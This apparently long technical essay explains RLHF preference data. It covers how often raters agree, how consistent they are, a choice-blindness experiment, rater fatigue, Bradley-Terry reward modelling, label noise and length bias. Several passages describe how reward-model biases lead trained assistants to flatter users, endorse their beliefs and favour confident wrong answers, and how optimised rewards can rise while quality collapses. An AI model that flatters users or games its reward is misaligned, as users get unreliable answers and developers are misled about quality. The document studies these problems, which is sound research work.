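Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as contested when raters chose different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this measure, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's first release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training on it could not tell from the data how common they were.

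Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes of disagreement. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each cause. The columns add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
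| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical depth | 10 | 10 |
| Safety concerns | 16 | 0 |
| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5 | 4 |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4 | 4 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

The shares are rough because the samples were small, and three of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs and agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, length is the most common cause in both datasets, and errors account for between a seventh and a quarter of the contested pairs.

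When two raters choose different answers, their choices alone don't show whether one of them made an error or they have different values. If one rater missed that an answer gives the wrong year for the Moon landing, that rater will probably switch once someone points it out. If one rater thinks a person who failed a test needs sympathy and another thinks they need a study plan, more information will not make them agree. A developer who asks for a short reason with each choice can often tell these cases apart.

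When raters disagree about values or taste, developers can keep every rater's choice instead of discarding the minority's. Zhang and colleagues do this to train reward models that predict a range of scores instead of one number. A wide range then marks an answer that people are likely to disagree about. The researchers argue for this because standard reward models prefer one answer about as decisively when people are split as when they agree, and a language model trained on those rewards learns to favour a single point of view.

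Other developers prefer one consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users think the assistant should, or asking a question whenever a request is unclear. Users can then predict what the assistant will do, and the company can publish its rule and take responsibility for it. A rule can also protect a minority that would lose every vote. The drawback is that someone at the company decides the rule, and the raters' opinions then matter much less. Such assistants may also do badly in automated tests. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and mark models down for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They suggest removing contested pairs from those tests.

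The table suggests that a developer could use both approaches. An assistant could adapt to each user's preferences about length and formatting, which can reasonably differ, but it is harder to justify letting a user's taste determine its answer to a dangerous request. Adapting to individuals is difficult, however. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to their own questions with and without facts from their past conversations. They preferred the answers with those facts 38.7% of the time and the answers without them 41.9% of the time, and called the rest about the same. When the researchers told the model to personalise wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

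### How often raters agree

Published agreement rates range from just over 50% to about 80%. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets, contains about 160,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. People judged 300 samples to check *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically.

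| Judgements | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's researchers and its raters | 63% |
| HH-RLHF, judged again by Wu's participants | 50 Prolific workers and the published labels | 56.1% |
| Pairs of research reports | Experts with each other | 71.4% |
| *TaP* samples | Human annotators with each other | Nearly 80% |
| Answers with and without memory | Ten people with themselves, three days later | 68.0% |

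Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the research reports, this gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.43. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. We would expect this pattern if some disagreement comes from taste, since a claim about the law is easier to check than a judgement about a painting.

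A simple model can convert agreement rates into estimates of accuracy. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and two raters each find it independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that each rater is right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 56.1% means about 67%. Wu infers a lower error rate, 10–15%, from the 63% agreement. The simple model counts every difference of taste as a mistake, so the true error rate is probably lower than the model suggests.

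*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels can predict them, but that limit is too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and presumably two of the three agreed on the rest. A program that always sided with the majority would then match an individual expert's label about 86% of the time.

Combined judgements can also be stable when individual raters often disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies how people react to advertising in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its judgements into two random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random mistakes cancel out across many judgements, but a bias that raters share, such as preferring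 long answers, would appear in both halves without lowering the reliability.

### Asking the same person twice

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better", but only 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and ten people is a very small group.

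Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help. Another gave a score of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

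They argue that these cases differ in kind. Nobody has a real opinion about a routine greeting, so the score contains no information about values. The person rating the Kanye West reply could see it as balanced or as evasive, and the score depended on which thought came to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because the person forms it when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges clearly different scores. They attributed 57% to a missing opinion, 32% to a constructed preference and only one case to a real but unsettled view. The researchers had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how often raters in general lack an opinion.

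Ghafouri and colleagues accept that in some cases the effect is ordinary noise, which a better statistical model could handle. A rater who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, and training on it is reasonable. But more data won't help when the rater never had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters judged requests less harmful on average, so their errors lean in one direction.

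### The swapped answers

Wu tested how firmly raters hold their choices by secretly changing those choices. The method comes from a 2005 study in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, often confidently. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

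Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, with left and right positions assigned at random. Participants read the context and the two answers side by side and selected the better one. On half of the trials, a second page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. This page had no A or B label and did not show the other answer. On four of these trials per person, it showed the answer the participant had rejected.

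Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. In one trial, a participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the Moon and the Sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

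Wu then sorted the reasons participants wrote. In 21.0% of the swaps, the reason fitted the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, it fitted the answer originally chosen, so the participant remembered something about the choice without noticing, or mentioning, the change. In 35.5%, the reason was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described the swap although they had not objected to any during the task. In all, 40% showed some awareness of it.

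The 91% figure is accurate, but it only measures how often people failed to object, and some of them may have been confused or polite, or just wanted to finish. The 21% figure is the clearest evidence of people adopting a preference they had not expressed. The answers were also short, at 50 to 500 characters, and the topics often didn't matter much to the participants. People choosing between two long legal memos might well notice a swap.

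The 50 raters were Prolific workers, not professionals, and Wu says the rate may differ in professional settings. Many rating tools keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap obvious, and most don't ask for a written reason. Wu gives a confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the rate of unnoticed swaps, but this treats the 200 trials as independent. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the true interval is probably wider. Language models sorted most of the written reasons, with some manual checking.

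The experiment suggests that many choices between short answers don't reflect strong opinions, and that asking raters to justify a choice afterwards is a poor way to check it. It doesn't show that labels in HH-RLHF or any other dataset are wrong, because real rating systems don't swap people's answers.

### Tiredness, strain and chatbots

A study of a related task gives good evidence of how raters' work changes over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled tweets in that language as positive, negative or neutral, in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. They also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of labelling without much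 thought. This trend was clearest for two of the three.

The students also worked faster, with the typical gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. This did not explain the fall in agreement, because they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady, and agreement dropped most sharply later, when their speed had levelled off. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time all three labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they did so within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and the last. The later batches came close to tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days.

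Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement mainly to scheduling and fatigue. Another possible reason is that students working at the same time talked to each other, even though the software hid their labels from one another. That would have raised the early agreement, and part of the fall would then come from the students judging independently again. The study covered only three people labelling tweets, so its findings may not carry over to preference comparisons, which take longer and involve more reading.

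In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the strain of spending weeks on distressing material might lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. A model trained on their choices would then learn to give more of these answers. The distressing material could be in the comparisons themselves, if they deal with abuse or self-harm, or in harmful content that the same workers label on other days. The paper contains a hypothesis, a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. The pilot would test whether the audit can detect the proposed style in models' answers, but it could not show that raters' strain had caused it.

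The paper does explain why a large number of raters would not solve the problem. If a fifth of the judgements come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by three points, however many judgements the developer collects. Shared conditions also reduce how much a large group can tell the developer. When raters work in clusters of n people whose judgements have a correlation of r within the cluster, the effective number of independent raters is

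effective number = total raters ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 1,000 raters fall into clusters of 200 and judgements within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the group provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare answers.

Journalists and researchers have documented low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads and little psychological support in content moderation and safety labelling. There is much less evidence about the conditions of raters who compare ordinary answers. Poor conditions could plausibly harm preference data, but nobody has shown how much. Developers have good reason to treat raters decently even if the effect on data is small.

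Raters may also ask a chatbot to do the work. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting text written by a language model, and Wu disabled copying and pasting and screened for suspicious response patterns. These measures can help when raters write out their reasons, but a rater who only clicks on A or B leaves no text to examine. If raters began to rely on chatbots, their agreement rate would probably rise, and a developer might mistake this for an improvement. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people.

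### Checks a developer can run

The most direct check is to show a rater some pairs again after a few days and count how often the rater makes the same choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how alike two answers were, reversed the order of the answers on the repeat. Reversing the order shows whether a rater tends to pick one side of the screen, which people may do without knowing it. Wu cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position. Repeats cost money, but Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set would be informative.

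Researchers can check raters' attention by including items with a known answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical answers, so anyone who reported a difference was not reading them. *LLMAdBench* asked a question with a verifiable answer and kept only the judgements that passed this and its other quality filters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 original judgements (16%) for failed attention checks, unusual behaviour or incomplete pairs. These checks catch raters who are not trying, but not those who are trying and have no firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

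Giving each pair to several raters reduces random mistakes. If raters work independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time and the majority of five about 90%. Using three raters instead of one triples the cost and removes a little over a third of the mistakes. The gain is smaller if the raters share the same habits. A majority vote hides any real disagreement, so developers should keep each person's choice as well as the result. They should also record when each judgement was made, as Abdulmumin and colleagues did. Agreement in that project declined in the later batches, but the average kappa over the whole project was still 0.76, which is excellent by the usual convention.

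Developers can also record how sure the rater was. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices to build and test its reward model, because people did not reliably repeat their "slightly better" ones. This left 291 of the 821 judgements that had passed its quality checks. Discarding the rest loses most of the judgements, including the close calls, where a developer may most want to know what people think. Giving them less weight would be a compromise. Keeping them at full weight is risky because Wu found that wrong labels on close pairs damage a reward model far more than wrong labels on clear ones.

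None of these checks detects a rater who consistently interprets the instructions differently from everyone else. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeated-item check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups use a criterion differently.

The developer also has to decide what to do with raters who fail. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters had scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average. They were not necessarily right, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without having thought carefully. Background, politics and personality explained almost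 none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot screen for it when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing these raters produces a better reward model.

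## Turning judgements into a reward model

After collecting and checking comparisons, a developer can train the reward model. The usual method is to take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give higher numbers to the responses raters preferred.

### From a choice to a score

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

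P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, rA and rB are the answers' scores, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's.

The formula also works backwards, from people's choices to the gap between the scores:

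rA − rB = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Here P stands for P(A over B), and ln is the natural logarithm. If people choose the short reply to the student who failed a test in 70% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 means little by itself, and the scores can't be used to compare an answer about the Moon landing with a reply to the student. The formula also makes gaps add up. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C has to be 1.69, so the formula predicts they prefer A to C 84% of the time, though real people may not be that consistent.

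For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the rater's choice badly:

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)))))

Here x is the prompt, yw is the answer the rater chose (w for winner), yl is the answer the rater rejected (l for loser), and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The fraction is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.36 when that probability is 70% and 1.20 when it is 30%.

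Training changes the scores to lower the average loss. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the student, 70 choose the short one, and the gap is already 0.85, which means the model gives the short reply a 70% chance of being chosen. The 70 choices each widen the gap with a strength of 0.3, and the other 30 each narrow it with a strength of 0.7. Both sides total 21, so the gap stays where it is. In practice most pairs have only one rater, and the reward model learns the 70% preference from many similar pairs.

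### One score for two groups

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters judge the same underlying quality, with some randomness. Suppose instead that 60% of raters choose the short reply to the student nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose the list of advice nine times in ten. Together they choose the short reply 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), which gives a reward gap of 0.32. Each group alone would have a gap of 2.20 in its favoured direction. Raters who all shared a weak preference for the short reply would produce the same pooled data.

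*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, a passing mood, or information that the rater could see and the model could not.

They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they need in order to pay for college.

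For example, suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point from the nuisance of reading about the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers. If everyone chooses in their own interest, 80% of the choices favor the answer that leaves out the grant, and the answer that mentions it scores 1.39 lower.

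Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, scores trained in this way rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ranking matches the average benefit when hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, so the problem arises when an answer matters much more to some people than to others.

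Giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme views steer the model. Raters can already influence a Borda count by lying. Someone who wants the short reply to win could always vote against its closest rival, even when the alternative is worse. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but organised groups of users might.

### Modelling a range of scores, or separate groups

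One remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, as Zhang and colleagues' models do. In one version of distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer an average score and a spread.

A developer can use the spread to rank answers cautiously. Suppose detailed instructions for something dangerous score 2 on average with a spread of 3, because some raters found them helpful and others found them harmful, while a refusal scores 1 with a spread of 0.5. The instructions have the higher average. But if the developer ranks answers by the score each would exceed 99% of the time, which is the average minus 2.33 spreads, the refusal ranks higher, with −0.2 against −5.0.

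Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Pooling the two halves hides which criterion the rater used. They gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and measured the percentage of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher.

| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness pairs |
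|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Average and spread, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

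Both versions that predicted a range did slightly worse on the jailbreaks than the single score until the researchers ranked answers cautiously. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on these scores, though they expected that one would behave accordingly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the range for diagnosis. From it they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. For the models with an average and a spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have good reason to read the pairs with the widest spreads.

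Another remedy is to train a separate reward model for each objective or group and combine them openly. This requires a record, like PRISM's, of who made each comparison or which objective they were applying. If raters understood "helpful" differently, there may be no group or objective to record. Someone also has to choose the weights. With separate models for the two groups in the student example, weighting by group size gives the short reply a lead of 0.44 instead of 0.32, but a developer who cared more about students with an imminent resit could choose weights that put the other reply ahead. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit the preferences of individual users.

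### What wrong labels do

Labelling mistakes weaken a preference in much the same way as disagreement. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time but a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the answer wins 68% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The table repeats this calculation for other preferences.

| True preference | True gap | Preference in the data | Learned gap |
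|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Random label flips shrink the score gap most for strong preferences. With a fifth of the labels flipped, no gap can exceed 1.39, so the reward model scores a dangerous mistake almost as if it were a moderate flaw. But random flips reverse a preference only if they affect more than half of the labels, so the better answer still scores higher in every row.

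A bias that raters share can reverse a close preference. If people would choose an accurate correction over a flattering reply 55% of the time, but a liking for flattery lowers that to 45%, the reward gap changes from 0.20 in favour of the correction to 0.20 in favour of the flattering reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this kind of bias in the reward to systematic bias among the people who label the data.

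### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment suggested that many labels are unstable, also measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model. He randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. He then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on each version and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

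Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the chosen and the rejected answer's scores on the test pairs. For the smaller model, the gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one when 32.6% were wrong. The halving point of 25% calculated above for weak preferences lies between the two. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and companies typically use much larger reward models than either.

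Accuracy, the share of test pairs where the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, hardly changed for the smaller model until the labels were almost pure noise.

| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | – | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

At 10% corruption, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model reversed its verdict on about 11% of the test pairs. The loss was small because roughly 6% of verdicts went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might also occur between any two training runs. Swapping the closest 30% of pairs reversed more verdicts (40%) than swapping the clearest 30% (23%).

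The scores also became more closely tied to length as the labels got worse. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the score rises exactly in line with length. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but these figures come from two different measures, and the 0.39 compares only the rank order of scores and lengths. On the ordinary measure, used in the table, the correlation peaked at 0.29 and fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had bunched together near zero. The rank measure still supports Wu's main point that a reward model trained on labels with no information tends to rank longer answers higher, rather than ranking answers at random.

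Finally, Wu tested the corrupted models with best-of-N, in which a program draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Wu drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each corrupted reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Picks made with that model's own scores gained 0.335, while picks made with the 50% model were practically no better than random answers. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have believed that the answers were improving.

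The clean reward model judged the selected answers in this test, and no person read them, so the clean model looks good almost by definition. The decline across the corrupted models is more informative, but it shows only how much they differed from the clean model, whose own labels contained many errors.

### Length and style

Answer length was a problem for reward models long before researchers deliberately corrupted labels. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, the Stack dataset ranks technical answers by users' upvotes, and RLCD contains preferences generated by a program. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the original pairs and another after discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

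| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the ordinary reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Its correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's raters preferred longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models stayed close to 50/50 on most training examples. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when those predictions were wrong. Length is easy to learn and matches the raters' choice somewhat more often than not, so a model can rely on it instead of learning qualities that are harder to detect.

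The researchers then trained language models with length as the only reward, up to a target. AI judges preferred these models to the fine-tuned starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned reward. The judges may themselves favour length, but picking the longest of eight answers did worse, so the training had improved more than length.

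Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a reward model that ignored length altogether would also be wrong. On WebGPT, balancing the data removed the link between reward and length, but it also removed almost all of the reward model's accuracy. Singhal and colleagues had more success adding training pairs in which the losing answer answered a different question. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other datasets, without lowering accuracy.

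Several newer reward models have the opposite problem and score long answers too low. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. For each of a set of school maths problems, the researchers prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. Padding should not affect whether the correct answer ranks above the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance on the two answers of similar length, but often ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models penalised padding so heavily that they could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

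Surface features other than length can also raise a score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a preference for bullet points where prose would suit better, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and a confident wrong answer usually outscored a hesitant wrong one. This bias works against OpenAI's instruction to InstructGPT's raters to reward admissions of uncertainty. Scores also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled particular language models' writing.

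Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They took the difference between a reward model's average internal activity on long correct answers and on short correct answers, which gave them a direction that represents length. Removing that direction before computing the score reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest model. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% across all five models. A similar step reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. They also tried it on the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, but it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind.

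### Checks that reveal a bad reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. A bad reward model can still score well on this test. Accuracy counts only which answer scored higher, so it doesn't show when the gap between the scores shrinks, even though the size of that gap affects later training. The held-out labels also come from the same raters as the training labels, so if the raters favour long answers, a reward model that does the same is marked correct. Singhal and colleagues' balanced models were less biased but had lower accuracy.

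*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to answers from the model in training, which may look quite unlike those in a benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) gives an example in which two judge models with similar benchmark scores each supervised the training of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in separate tests one of the resulting models kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

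Held-out accuracy is still worth measuring. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted how well they picked answers in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter limit on attempts to fix a bias. They construct four cases in which a fix gets identical results on every possible test that uses a fixed set of answers. In one case the fix works cleanly, in two it shifts the bias to another feature, with or without an overall gain, and in the fourth it goes too far. The cases differ only in the language model about to be trained, which such tests leave out. In their own experiment, penalising length made answers shorter but more overconfident, and accuracy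 on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule this out.

The easiest useful check is to compare the reward model with a rule that always chooses the longer answer. If the rule does nearly as well, the model may have learned little more than to prefer length. Developers can also measure the correlation between score and length, but they should do so among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers the reward model has to choose between. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that had cut the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured or penalised length before.

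Matched pairs like Fein and colleagues' maths answers isolate one feature at a time. Where no answer key exists, a developer can collect cases in which people's preferences went against a surface cue such as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this with real votes, keeping pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will do badly on these pairs, even if its overall accuracy is good.

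Wu compared models with one another to detect bad labels. A statistical test across five training runs detected label corruption as low as 10%. A test on single models detected it 64% of the time at 10% corruption and every time at 20% or more. Both tests need a reference model trained on clean labels, which developers rarely have. A small set of pairs judged by several careful raters could serve as a partial substitute.

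The check closest to real use is to have the reward model choose among many new answers, then have people, or a judge not used in its training, compare its picks with answers chosen at random. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this, or a short training run, with at least two language models from different families. They also recommend tracking the length, confidence and sycophancy of the selected answers along with their correctness. These checks can miss biases that nobody thought to measure, so it is also worth having people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

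## Training against the reward, and how sycophancy grows

Once a developer has a reward model, the last stage of training changes the policy so that it writes higher-scoring answers. In the process, the assistant picks up the reward model's biases. If raters mildly prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can end up endorsing most of what its users believe, and researchers can now predict fairly precisely when to expect this.

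### The objective and its solution

As with InstructGPT, a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, which researchers call the base policy. For each prompt, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL

KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ πbase(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and πbase(y) is the probability that the base policy gives it. KL is zero when the two policies are identical.

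This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = πbase(y) × exp(β × r(y)) ÷ Z

The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, r(y), then divides by Z, the sum of the multiplied probabilities, so that the results add up to 1. If two answers start out equally probable and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as probable when β is 4.

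β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. At zero the policy doesn't change, and as β grows the policy gives its highest-scoring answers more often. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards. Real training only approximates this solution, because an algorithm such as PPO adjusts a network's parameters and cannot set the probability of each answer separately.

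In best-of-N, the number of draws, N, has the same role as β. Shapira and colleagues give the exact factor by which an answer's probability changes as N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that it outscores. With 16 draws, an answer that beats 95% of the others becomes about seven times as probable, while the probability of an average one falls almost to zero.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

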